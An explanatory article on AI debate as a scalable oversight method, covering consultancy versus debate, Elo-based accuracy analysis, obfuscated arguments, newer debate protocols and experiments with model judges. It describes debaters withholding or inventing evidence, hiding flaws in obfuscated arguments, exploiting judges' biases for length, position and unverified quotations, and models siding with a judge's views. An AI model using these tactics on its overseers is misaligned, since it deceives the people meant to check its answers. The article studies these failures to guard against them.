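# AI debate and judge accuracy: when two-sided argument makes persuasive models informative

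## The question, the debate format and how it is scored

In AI debate, two language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge chooses between them. The judge can be a person or another model, and usually has less information or ability than the debaters. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI, proposed the format as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Developers commonly train models on human ratings, which stop being useful once the rater cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one that looks right. A second copy of the model might point out what the rater would miss. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. It trains the debaters through self-play, in which copies of one model argue against each other and learn from who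 wins.

A model that is good at convincing people can convince them of false things. Developers who want a model to help people reach true beliefs can limit its persuasive ability, but this would probably make it worse at explaining things that are true. They can instead keep the ability and change the setting, for instance by giving the model an opponent. It is not obvious that an opponent helps. Leike and colleagues (2018) asked early on, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, whether people could judge a debate accurately if the debaters were better than them at persuasion and deception. But Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, that more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive lone advisers made the judge less accurate.

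The lone adviser comes from consultancy, a format that *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced as the one-sided comparison for debate. A single consultant argues for an assigned answer, which is correct half the time. The judge can ask questions before deciding.

### One question from start to finish

This invented example follows the rules of Khan and colleagues. In a science-fiction story of about 5,000 words, a freight pilot named Tolland lands on a mining moon with a hold full of seed and refuses to unload it. The question is why she refuses. Answer A, which is correct, is that she has learned that the governor plans to sell the seed off-world. Answer B is that she believes the seed is diseased. Both debaters have the whole story, while the judge has only the question and the two answers.

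The debaters are copies of one model with nearly identical instructions, and the experimenters tell neither of them which answer is right. In each of three rounds, the debaters read everything from the earlier rounds, then write up to 150 words each at the same time. They can quote the story. A simple program labels each quotation verified if it matches the text word for word, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, and unverified if it does not. The judge is told to trust only verified quotations.

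In round one, the debater for A quotes the governor naming his price to a buyer, and the debater for B quotes a line about the smell of rot when Tolland opens the hold. Both quotations are in the story, and a judge who stopped here might well lean towards B, since rotten cargo is an obvious reason not to deliver. In round two, the debater for A quotes the sentence after the rot line, which says that one sack had taken in water and the rest were dry. The debater for B objects that Tolland never heard the governor's conversation, and adds a quotation in which she tells her mechanic that the whole load is blighted. The story has no such sentence, so the program marks it unverified. In round three, the debater for A points to that mark and quotes a line in which Tolland reads the governor's cable to the buyer and burns it. The debater for B can now argue only from the smell, and the judge picks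 A.

The debater for A scores a win, and the judge scores a correct answer. If the judge is a model, the experimenters also show it the same debate with the two answers in swapped positions, because model judges tend to favour an answer because of where it appears.

In a consultancy on the same question, a single consultant argues for answer B. It may write up to 300 words a round, so the total limit is 900 words, the same as in the debate. The consultant quotes the smell of rot. When the judge asks whether anything in the story suggests that the seed was sound, the consultant replies with another gloomy quotation and leaves out the dry sacks. The judge cannot tell whether the consultant is withholding contrary evidence or has none to report. Khan and colleagues found that this was by far the most common cause of human judges' mistakes in consultancies.

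The example makes debate look better than it is. When the human judges got a debate wrong, it was usually because the debater on the correct side never found the decisive line.

### Persuasiveness and accuracy

Persuasiveness is how often a model gets the judge to choose its side. Computing it requires only the judge's verdicts. Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge picks the correct answer, so computing it also requires an answer key.

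Some answers are easier to defend than others, so each pair of debaters argues every question twice, swapping sides, and the experimenters average the two win rates. The debater with an average above one half is the more persuasive of the pair. To rank many debaters at once, Khan and colleagues converted win rates into Elo ratings, the skill scores familiar from chess. If two debaters have ratings E1 and E2, the first should win this share of their debates:

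1 / (1 + 10^((E2 − E1) / 400))

A lead of 100 points predicts a win rate of 64%, and a lead of 200 points predicts 76%. Experimenters can produce debaters of different strengths by using different models or by using best-of-N, which samples N arguments and keeps the one that a scoring model rates most persuasive. Neither the point ratings nor these methods require the answer key.

With an answer key, each model can have two ratings, one for the debates in which it argued for the correct answer and one for the rest. The gap between them is the correct-side advantage. Experimenters measure judge accuracy in matches between two copies of the same model. The copies have the same overall skill and differ only in which one argues for the correct answer, so under the Elo formula the judge's accuracy depends only on the correct-side advantage. Accuracy is 50% for an advantage of zero, 64% for 100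 points and 76% for 200. Making debaters more persuasive therefore helps the judge only if it helps the correct side more than the incorrect side. Whether it does depends on the questions, the evidence and the judge, and the definition of persuasiveness doesn't guarantee it.

This matters because people most want help with questions that have no answer key. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on mathematics problems with known answers, but in their debate runs they used the answers only for measurement, not for training. As they point out, a developer who had such labels would train on them. A developer without labels can raise and measure the win rate, but cannot see whether the judge is getting more questions right or falling for more bad arguments. The second possibility is judge exploitation, which means winning the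 judge's approval through its errors or biases instead of through correct argument. If experiments with known answers show that accuracy rises with persuasiveness in a given format, that gives some reason to trust the win rate where the answers are unknown. The strength of that reason depends on how closely the new setting resembles the experiments.

Judge accuracy can also mislead. Khan and colleagues advise against tuning debaters for it, because models trained to be honest sometimes concede when assigned the wrong answer. If a debater concedes every time it is on the wrong side, the judge scores 100%, but the protocol is useless for any question where the model itself cannot identify the wrong side.

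### Why the judge cannot read the story

The debaters can read the hidden story and the judge cannot. This information asymmetry stands in for the situation that people worry about, in which the judge knows less or reasons less well than the model. OpenAI's announcement of the original proposal, *AI safety via debate* (2018), describes using a judge who lacks knowledge in place of one who lacks ability, because the language models of the day could not hold a serious argument. In that first experiment, two programs saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing pixels, six in all, to an image classifier that saw nothing else. One program argued for the true digit and the other for a false one.

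Michael and colleagues tested debate with realistic text hidden from the judge. They used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long passages. They kept only questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the passage and that all readers got right with unlimited time. The passages were obscure science fiction, so prior knowledge was almost no help, and in 91% of debates the judge's opening estimate was between 45% and 55%. Each round could reveal on average at most 1.8% of the story. Any accuracy above chance therefore had to come from the debate.

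Khan and colleagues also tested debates in which the judge and debaters were the same model with the same information. Debate mostly did worse than letting the model answer alone, and a judge in this setup can rely on its own knowledge and ignore the transcript. Pairing stronger debaters with a weaker judge did not improve the judge's performance either, and the researchers suspected that the judge was too poor at weighing arguments. Hiding the text from the judge let them use the best model available at the time, GPT-4-Turbo, while keeping it dependent on the debaters.

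This setup is somewhat artificial. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, objected that very capable AI will differ from people in much more than access to a document, including in mathematics and logic, and they added tasks with no hidden text. The format also depends heavily on checked quotations. Irving and colleagues had required that revealed context cannot be a lie, because nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin is never shown. Khan and colleagues concede that without verified quotations the debater on the wrong side could invent a different story. Many real disputes have no equivalent to checking quotations word for word against an agreed text.

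Recent work has moved towards gaps in ability between debaters and judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments before non-experts and less capable models, with no text hidden from the judges. Since such judges may already hold a view, the researchers recorded each judge's answer and confidence before the debate and measured the change. "Knows less than the debaters" thus covers several conditions, and a result from one may not hold in another. Irving raised this point in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, asking in what respect the debaters know more.

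### Why the consultant is wrong half the time

Michael and colleagues gave two reasons for the coin flip. It matches debate, where one of two answers is correct and the judge starts at even odds. It also simulates a worst case of training on human ratings, in which raters cannot tell true claims from false ones and the model learns to sound right either way.

Because a coin flip decides whether the consultant argues for the correct answer, its win rate limits how accurate the judge can be. Let c be the share of consultancies that the consultant wins when it has the correct answer, and w the share it wins when it has the wrong one. Its persuasiveness is (c + w) / 2, and the judge's accuracy is (c + 1 − w) / 2. If the consultant always wins, its persuasiveness is 100% and the judge's accuracy is exactly 50%. If it wins 80% of the time, the judge's accuracy is at most 70%, which requires the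 consultant to win every time it has the correct answer. Above 50%, each additional percentage point of persuasiveness lowers the judge's maximum accuracy by one point. Actual accuracy can still vary below that limit, so the experiments are informative, but the finding that persuasive consultants make judges less accurate is partly built into the design. Debate has no such limit, because one debater's win is the other's loss.

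How far does this describe real advice? *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that ordinary use of AI has the structure of consultancy: one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. But an ordinary assistant does not pick its answer by tossing a coin, and on many questions it is right far more than half the time. Kenton and colleagues said in their 2024 study that consultancy was probably a weak baseline for this reason. Researchers have since used several other formats:

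- In open consultancy, which Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, named, the model argues for the answer it has chosen itself.
- In double consultancy the judge reads a case for each answer, but neither advocate sees the other's. Comparing it with debate separates the value of hearing both sides from the value of rebuttal.
- In proposer-critic debate one model gives an answer and a second assesses or attacks it before the judge decides. Kenton and colleagues used this form in their 2026 training study. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) used it partly because the one-sided comparison then involves no forced arguing for falsehoods.

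### Debate without a judge

A separate line of research, usually called multi-agent debate, uses a very different format. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had several copies of a model answer a question independently, then read one another's answers and revise their own over a number of rounds, and the copies usually converged. They had no sides to defend and no outside judge to persuade. On arithmetic problems, three copies debating for two rounds reached 82% accuracy, compared with 67% for a single copy and 69% for a majority vote among independent answers.

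Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested such systems on seven benchmarks and found that voting alone explained most of the gain. With one small model, voting among five independent answers averaged 77%, against 74% for the best discussion scheme. They also proved that, in a simplified model, discussion leaves an agent's expected belief in the correct answer unchanged from round to round. The proof assumes that each agent updates by counting how many peers gave each answer, without weighing their reasons. That assumption doesn't fit judged debate, where the count is always one against one and the judge can rely only on the debaters' reasons and its own knowledge. Even so, readers sometimes take results like these as evidence against AI debate in general.

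## Theory: when competition between advocates should favour the truth

### When every advocate gets more persuasive

The judge's accuracy in a consultancy is (c + 1 − w) / 2, where c and w are the consultant's win rates when arguing for the correct and the wrong answer. A consultant that wins 90% of the time when right and 40% when wrong gives the judge 75% accuracy. If more training raises those rates to 95% and 60%, the consultant's persuasiveness rises from 65% to 77.5%, but the judge's accuracy falls to 67.5%.

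Accuracy fell here because w rose by 20 points and c by only 5. The consultant was already winning most of the cases in which it argued for the correct answer, so its added skill mostly helped it win cases in which it argued for the wrong one.

In a debate between two copies of one model, the judge's accuracy depends only on how much arguing the correct side helps a debater win. If it adds g Elo points to the debater's rating, accuracy is 1 / (1 + 10^(−g/400)), which reaches 91% at 400 points. If training adds 300 points to the model whichever side it argues, the judge's accuracy doesn't change.

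An invented example shows how differently the two formats respond. Treat the judge's resistance to a lone consultant as an opponent with a fixed Elo rating. Put the consultant 100 points above the judge when it has the correct answer and 100 points below when it has the wrong one, so that g is 200. Then raise its skill by the same amount on both sides:

| Points added on both sides | Consultant's persuasiveness | Judge accuracy in consultancy | Judge accuracy in debate |
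| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 64% | 76% |
| 200 | 74% | 60% | 76% |
| 400 | 90% | 55% | 76% |

A general rise in persuasiveness that would severely reduce the judge's accuracy in a consultancy can therefore leave it unharmed in a debate, but accuracy improves only if g grows. Khan and colleagues measured whether g grew for their debaters. The value of g is an average over questions, and it can be negative on questions where the judge holds a stubborn misconception. At −100 points, the judge is right 36% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

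### The debate game and its central claim

Irving and colleagues gave reasons to expect a positive g. In their version of the game, two agents see a question, each chooses its own answer instead of being assigned one, and they take turns making short statements. The judge then decides which agent said the most useful true things. The agents may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss.

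"AI Safety via Debate" centrally claims that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that holds, the hope is that the game has only honest equilibria, meaning pairs of strategies in which both agents tell the truth as convincingly as they can and neither could do better by changing strategy alone. The paper treats the claim as something to test in each setting. It also considers making the contest less adversarial by rewarding both agents whenever both are honest. But nobody has a definition of honesty to build into the reward, and two agents with a shared interest could agree on a consistent lie.

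"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each statement might change the judge's mind, so the debate should run until one agent has nothing left to say that would change it again. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. The full case for any destination is a huge tree of points and counterpoints. The debate follows a single branch, and if both agents choose their moves well, the end of that branch is evidence about the whole tree.

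To show how far this could reach, Irving and colleagues modelled the human judge as a fast algorithm and used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. A judge working alone can answer questions in P, those a computer can solve quickly. With one adviser who supplies a proof, the judge can settle questions in NP, where a correct "yes" has a proof that is quick to check. Letting an opponent reply extends the range of questions the judge can settle, and each additional turn extends it again. If the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, debate covers PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

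Counting primes shows how a weak judge manages this. There are 18 primes below 64, but Alice claims 19. Asked for the count in each half of the range, she answers 11 below 32 and 8 above. The first count is right, so Bob challenges the second. Alice then splits the upper half in two, and Bob again picks the part with the false count. After six splits in all, Alice is defending the claim that 51 is prime. The judge divides 51 by 3 and rules for Bob, having done only some addition and checked one number. A range a trillion times larger would need only about 40 more splits.

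The result depends on a judge who gets the final small question right and on debaters who have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Bob can point to the false half only because he can count the primes in it. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy and do not expect real models to solve everything in PSPACE. They compare debate to the board game Go, where a beginner who could never choose the moves can still count the score at the end. But *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) acknowledges that few problems are naturally two-player zero-sum games.

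"AI Safety via Debate" gave some early support to the idea that debate favours the truth, using an experiment with handwritten digits. A classifier that saw six random pixels named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar chose the pixels, the honest player won on 88.9% of images if the liar had to name its false digit in advance, and on 74.4% if it did not. A good part of the gain therefore came from making the liar commit to one digit. Neither player could show a false pixel, and both used a search program that could consult the classifier without limit, so the experiment is weak evidence about arguments in words.

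Irving and colleagues anticipated many of the later objections. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, so a debater who opens with a popular falsehood may be hard to beat. Some good arguments combine many weak pieces of evidence, while a debate follows one line of argument. Others depend on concepts that the judge cannot learn during the debate. A win-or-lose verdict also encourages a debater who is behind to gamble on a misleading argument. A graded score might discourage this.

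### Rival advocates in economics

Economists had studied rival advocates long before this, mostly in settings where the advocates know more than the decision maker but reason no better. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, considered advocates who can withhold evidence but cannot forge it. A shrewd enough decision maker needs only one such advocate to get all the evidence. Suppose a buyer knows that the seller of a used car has all its service records. If the seller leaves out a year, the buyer assumes the worst about that year, so the seller might as well show everything. This works only if the buyer knows which records exist and what the seller wants. The judge in the freight-pilot example did not know that the story mentioned dry sacks, and so could not count their omission against the consultant.

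Competition between advocates can make up for an unsophisticated judge if the advocates' interests conflict enough. For any wrong decision the judge might make, some advocate must prefer the right one and have the evidence for it. Milgrom and Roberts showed that even a naive decision maker then reaches the decision that full information would support. Debate about a story the judge can't read comes close to these conditions, because one debater always wants the correct answer to win, has the whole text, and can support the answer with verifiable quotes. The crucial assumption is that nobody can forge evidence. The advocate must also recognise the decisive evidence, which the debaters in Khan and colleagues' study sometimes failed to do.

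*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) examines what motivates people to look for evidence when finding it takes effort and their pay can depend only on the final decision. In a simple example, an investigator can search for evidence on either side of a dispute. Each search succeeds half the time, and evidence on both sides cancels out, leaving the status quo in place. The investigator earns a bonus if the decision changes the status quo. A second search doesn't raise the chance of a bonus above one half, because it can cancel the first, so the investigator stops after one. If each side instead has its own advocate, paid only when that side wins, an advocate who doesn't search never wins. One who does search wins a quarter of the time when the other also searches, so a large enough bonus leads both to search.

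The drawback is that advocates hide whatever hurts their side. The advantage depends on tying pay only to the decision, because an employer who could observe and reward the search itself would have less need of rivals. Training a debater to win works the same way. The reward depends on the verdict, so the debater has a reason to search the text for whatever supports its side.

In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) reach the more discouraging conclusion that competition does not generally bring out more information. In their model, each sender chooses what evidence to produce, much as a drug company chooses which trial to run, and cannot distort the result. Competition is guaranteed to be no less informative than collusion, whatever the senders want, only if each sender can supply alone any additional information that the group could have supplied. When that condition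 fails, competing senders can leave the decision maker with less information than colluding senders would.

Two copies of one model reading the same story probably come close to meeting this condition, at least if they have room to quote what they need. A tight word limit, or a source that only one debater has, could stop them from meeting it.

### Obfuscated arguments

In these economic models, nobody gets stuck because a problem is too hard to compute. AI debaters can, and this creates the best-known failure of the original proposal, which *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater breaks an easy question into hard pieces, so that both debaters know the argument has a flaw somewhere but neither can find it.

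*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with prime numbers. In a small case, Alice claims that 8,051 is prime. It is actually 83 × 97, and both debaters can use a fast procedure, the Miller-Rabin test, to learn that it is not prime without finding its factors. If 8,051 is not prime, it must have a factor between 2 and 89, so Alice splits those numbers into eight groups of eleven and claims, for each group, that no number in it divides 8,051. Seven of these claims are true. Bob must choose one to challenge, and he loses if he chooses a true one.

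Bob can factor a number this small by trying the divisions, but that isn't feasible for a product of two primes hundreds of digits long. RSA encryption relies on that difficulty. With a number that large, Bob can only guess which group contains the factor. If he guesses right, Alice divides that group again and he has to guess again.

Alice doesn't know where the factor is either. She could write the argument quickly, and nobody in the debate can refute it, which is the reverse of what the central claim requires. The judge can't solve this by siding with Bob whenever he says there must be a flaw somewhere, since he could say that about any long, correct argument. Here Bob might explain the Miller-Rabin test instead, but a judge won't always be able to check a debater's reasons for doubting an argument.

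Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscation also emerged outside number theory, in earlier experiments where no one had designed it. In the accuracy formula, skill at obfuscation helps only the incorrect side, so debaters who acquire it could lower g while becoming more persuasive.

### Writing the whole argument out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscation by requiring Alice to write out every step of her argument in a form that a person could check. Bob names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge examines only that step. Alice can therefore no longer rely on a summary of work that neither debater has done. The debaters can also question copies of each other that have not seen the earlier exchange, which makes it harder to keep a false story consistent.

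In doubly-efficient debate, an honest debater provably needs only slightly more computation than it would take to solve the problem, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument becomes. The name refers to the modest work required of both the honest debater and the judge.

An extension of the theorem covers judgements that vary at random, since people do not always agree. In the paper's example, a review of whether caffeine helps college students learn, Alice excludes a study because of a methodological flaw and estimates that three quarters of people would agree the flaw is there. If Bob disputes this, the question goes to human raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to her estimate. Small errors in such estimates can add up over a long argument, so the theorem uses a number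 K to limit how sensitive the conclusion may be to a shift in human opinion. The required number of judgements grows with K squared.

A fixed number of judgements can still be large. With the constants in the published protocol, settling one disputed step would take millions of human ratings even with K set to 1. Those constants come from a proof, and a practical version would presumably need far fewer ratings.

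The assumptions impose more serious restrictions. There must be a complete argument that people could check in full, given enough time and patience, and some of a very capable system's conclusions may have none. The debaters must also predict human judgement very accurately. Human judgements may be noisy, but they cannot be consistently wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left all three as open problems. Writing out the full argument also takes a lot of work. For a large piece of software, Alice would have to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

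### Asking for probabilities instead of a flaw

Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 proposal, again breaks a claim into parts but no longer requires Bob to find the false one. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one of his probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

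In the example of the eight groups, Bob can say that exactly one of Alice's claims is false and that he doesn't know which, so he gives each claim a probability of 7/8. To gain from this, Alice has to show that one of these probabilities is too high or too low. She doesn't know where the factor is either, so she gains nothing on average whichever group she picks. Bob can win without finding the flaw because Alice is now the one who has to find an error.

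In every round but the last, Alice earns a reward if she correctly predicts how Bob's new estimates will conflict with his previous ones. In the last round, the comparison is with human judgement instead. The stakes rise each round, so an honest Alice who has fallen behind a lying Bob can catch up when a person checks a claim at the end.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest Alice has a strategy in this game that earns at least a certain average payoff against any opponent. They also proved that, for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob with computation comparable to hers can hold her average payoff below a limit that depends on how often her answers are correct. This second result also covers obfuscated arguments.

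The first result requires Alice to be able to answer every subclaim she raises. Her argument must also be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't greatly change the probability of the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion fails with probability at most ρ times ε, where ρ measures the argument's sensitivity. Suppose that two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the question is whether most of them do. The majority disappears only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong, so ρ = 4. A long chain of reasoning that fails if any step fails is much less stable. If Alice can find only unstable arguments for a true answer, the protocol rejects them, so it loses some correct answers to keep out false ones.

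The limit on Alice's payoff matters most for questions with no answer key, where a developer can't tell from an ordinary win rate whether the debaters are exploiting the judge. Under this game's assumptions, Alice can't earn a high average payoff unless most of her answers are correct, so a developer could tell from the payoff whether training had worked.

The drawback is that the guaranteed payoff is only 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels in the debate. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is 1/4,096. Bob's errors must be even smaller for the two guarantees to separate honest from dishonest play. The proof's bound on his computation grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, which alone contributes a factor of about 17 million.

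The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem. Three of the co-authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version uses a corrected definition. The guarantee also assumes that training reaches the equilibrium, but when Guan and Hou (2026) trained small models on the protocol in *When Debate Fails*, the models settled into degenerate strategies.

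### Judges who are wrong in predictable ways

Each of these protocols ends with a person answering a small question, and the proofs assume that answer is right, apart from random noise. Real judges also make systematic errors, which repeating the question does not remove. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) looked for a protocol that could tolerate some of these errors. He assumed that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions and that nobody knows which.

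Irving's protocol lets Bob rewrite the human answers to any set of questions that makes up no more than that fraction. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can then win only with an argument that has enough independent support to survive every such rewriting, so an argument that rests on one crucial human judgement fails. Irving was less sure what happens when the debaters have realistic limits on their computing power.

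A harder problem is that the error rate depends on which questions are counted. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they ordinarily meet, but trained debaters can steer towards strange questions on which people are nearly always wrong. If every debate ends on such a question, the 1% error rate offers no protection. Developers can observe which questions the debaters end on, but they still have to assume something about how often people get those right.

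The commenter Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε for questions with no known answers. Irving replied that larger and more expert teams could sometimes supply better answers for comparison. Failing that, he suggested, developers could raise ε until the system stopped being useful and then lower it slightly. He admitted that this method chooses ε for competitiveness rather than safety.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) address the same weakness in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. Carro and colleagues describe them as arguing that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce the risk.

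The familiar case for juries is that a majority is more reliable than its individual members. If judges err independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time with three judges and 87% with seven. On a question that misleads people, adding judges of the same kind makes the majority less reliable. If each judge has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right 35% of the time with three judges and 29% with seven.

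Diversity among judges helps by spreading their errors over different questions. Suppose that three judges are each wrong on 10% of questions. If they are all wrong on the same ones, the majority is also wrong on 10%. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 2.8%, and if no two of them are ever wrong together, it is never wrong. But a jury with a 2.8% error rate still fails on some questions, and a skilled debater might find them. Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris and his co-authors consider a jury's worst-case performance crucial, meaning its performance on the claims that an adversary can steer it towards.

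Their account leaves several questions of jury design open. Jurors might deliberate or vote separately, and more confident jurors might get more weight, which helps only if confidence tracks accuracy. Juries could also mix people with AI models, though adding models with the same blind spots would help little. Carro and colleagues ran the first tests of several of these designs, but their debaters argued fixed positions and so could not look for a jury's weak points.

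## Experiments that made debaters more persuasive, with models as judges

The theory doesn't settle whether the correct side gains more than the incorrect side when both debaters improve, so this has to be tested by experiment. Most later work starts from an experiment by Khan and colleagues. Their best debater and best judge were both GPT-4-Turbo, released in late 2023, and they also used Claude 2.1, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Mixtral 8x7B. These models are now several generations old, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

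### A tournament of 20 debaters

The debates followed the rules of the freight-pilot example, with a hidden QuALITY story, a quotation checker, three rounds and the same word limits for both formats. For each question, the researchers kept the correct answer and the wrong answer that QuALITY's annotators had found most tempting. They wanted a wrong answer that a debater could support with real quotations, because models tended to give up when defending an obvious falsehood.

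The researchers made the debaters more persuasive without training them, mainly with best-of-N. The debater wrote up to 32 versions of its argument for a round and used the one that made a scoring model most confident in the debater's answer. The scoring model had not seen the story, and it read each version beside a dummy reply in which the opponent said only that its own answer was best. In one example, about a man whom the narrator suspects of posing as an alien to get a job, one version left the scoring model 99.98% confident and another 95%.

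Khan and colleagues also tried critique-and-refinement. A critic with access to the story wrote several criticisms of a draft, the scoring model picked the most helpful one, and the debater rewrote the draft. This made debaters more persuasive, but not as much as best-of-N did. The researchers took this to mean that writing a useful criticism is harder than recognising a good argument.

Combining these methods with four underlying models gave 20 debaters. Each played four matches against different opponents on 291 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. The results determined their Elo ratings, with plain Claude 2.1 set at zero. Across the model judges, GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 was rated −60 and GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 was rated 141. The underlying model mattered more than the method of selecting arguments.

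The researchers measured judge accuracy on a separate set of 400 questions, with each debater arguing against a copy of itself. If a debater had earned its rating through some peculiarity of the first set of questions, that peculiarity would not have helped it on the second.

Debaters with higher ratings made the judge more accurate. Debaters were more persuasive when arguing for the correct answer than for the incorrect one, and this advantage was larger for those with higher overall ratings. The same trend appeared when Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo judged, although GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate judge at every debater level.

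GPT-4-Turbo as judge picked the correct answer 76% of the time after debates between the strongest debaters. It scored 48% when it saw only the question and the two answers, 54% after a consultancy, and 92.5% when it could read the story. Debate closed about 60% of the gap between the uninformed judge and the fully informed one, and consultancy closed about 13%. Human judges did better than the model judges in both debate and consultancy.

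### Better consultants, worse verdicts

Best-of-N also made lone consultants more persuasive, but the judge became less accurate. The consultants' win rate rose more when they argued for the wrong answer than when they argued for the right one. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models already argued well for correct answers, while sampling many arguments for a wrong answer turned up deceptive approaches that worked. Their data on debaters fit this idea. When a debater wrote 16 versions of an argument, the scores varied much more on the incorrect side, so discarding the weak versions could improve the argument more on that side.

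Part of the decline is built into consultancy, because consultants argue for the wrong answer half the time and one that always wins leaves the judge at 50% accuracy. Khan and colleagues included that endpoint as an extra data point when fitting lines to their consultancy results, so the lines partly reflect the design. The separate win rates for right and wrong consultants are firmer evidence, though the right ones probably had less room to improve.

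### Why the correct side gained more in debates

Best-of-N favoured the wrong side in consultancies but not in debates. The obvious difference is that debates include an opponent who has read the same story and can quote whatever a consultant would have left out. That alone does not explain why better debaters on both sides should widen the gap.

One explanation is that a story contains better evidence for the correct answer than for a wrong one. The debater with the correct answer can look for a sentence that proves it, while its opponent has to misrepresent sentences that mean something else. A more capable model is better at searching for either side, but usually only the correct side has a decisive sentence to find. In support of this explanation, stronger debaters used more verified quotations and longer ones, while weaker debaters invented more of theirs. Removing quotations altogether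 also lowered the judge's accuracy. If this explanation is right, persuasive debaters help because they are good at finding evidence, and they may not help in disputes where nobody can check the evidence.

Another explanation is that honesty training makes models worse at arguing for wrong answers. Developers had trained all these models to be honest, and Khan and colleagues often saw them concede when assigned the wrong answer. Rewording a small part of the consultant's instructions led to concessions on an extra 3% of questions. Any advantage that came from honesty training could disappear with a model that readily deceives. The researchers tried a version of GPT-4 without this training, but it could hardly follow the instructions, and no leading developer would give them a model trained to be helpful but not honest.

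A debater arguing for a wrong answer may believe it, so it isn't necessarily lying. To study belief separately from correctness, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, used moral dilemmas and contested questions that have no agreed answer. They asked four models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, each question five times and then again in different words, and kept the 145 of 300 questions on which every model's answer stayed consistent. The models then debated one another on both sides of each question, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge. All four had higher Elo ratings when they argued for positions they had said they believed, and consultancies showed a similar pattern.

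Carro and colleagues also had a version of GPT-5 compare the arguments each model had written for and against its own view. GPT-5 rated the arguments against the model's view as clearer and more relevant, and found that they cited more evidence. This complicates the honesty explanation, which the previous result seems to support, because the models apparently didn't put less effort into arguing against their own views.

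The judge's opinions may account for much of the pattern. In debates where both sides spoke at once, Haiku's verdicts on a given question agreed about 85% of the time, whichever models were arguing. If Haiku shared most of the debaters' opinions, as models with similar training might, a debater defending its own view was usually defending the judge's view too. Carro and colleagues also conclude that the judge's prior beliefs probably played a substantial role. Their experiment could not measure judge accuracy because the questions had no correct answers.

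The models seemed to treat agreeing with the judge as an advantage. When Carro and colleagues described a judge with opposing views and then let the models choose a side, the models often chose the judge's position over their own. They rarely switched without a description of the judge.

Honesty training also doesn't easily explain why the correct side's advantage grew in the tournament. If the incorrect side did worse because models were reluctant to argue for falsehoods, best-of-N should have discarded the arguments weakened by that reluctance and narrowed the gap. The search for evidence explains the growth better, although no experiment has cleanly separated the two explanations.

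### Biases in the judge

A debater can also win by exploiting a judge's habits, and Khan and colleagues documented four in their model judges:

- **Length.** When they told debaters to write 100, 200 or 300 words, the longer arguments earned higher ratings. They therefore rejected any argument shorter than 70 words or longer than 150.
- **Position.** Judges sometimes changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places. GPT-3.5-Turbo did so most, but even GPT-4-Turbo could be more than 98% confident while reversing itself.
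- **Overconfidence.** The models' confidence ran ahead of their accuracy, while human judges were underconfident.
- **Trust in unverified quotations.** Judges sometimes gave weight to quotations marked as unverified, despite instructions to ignore them.

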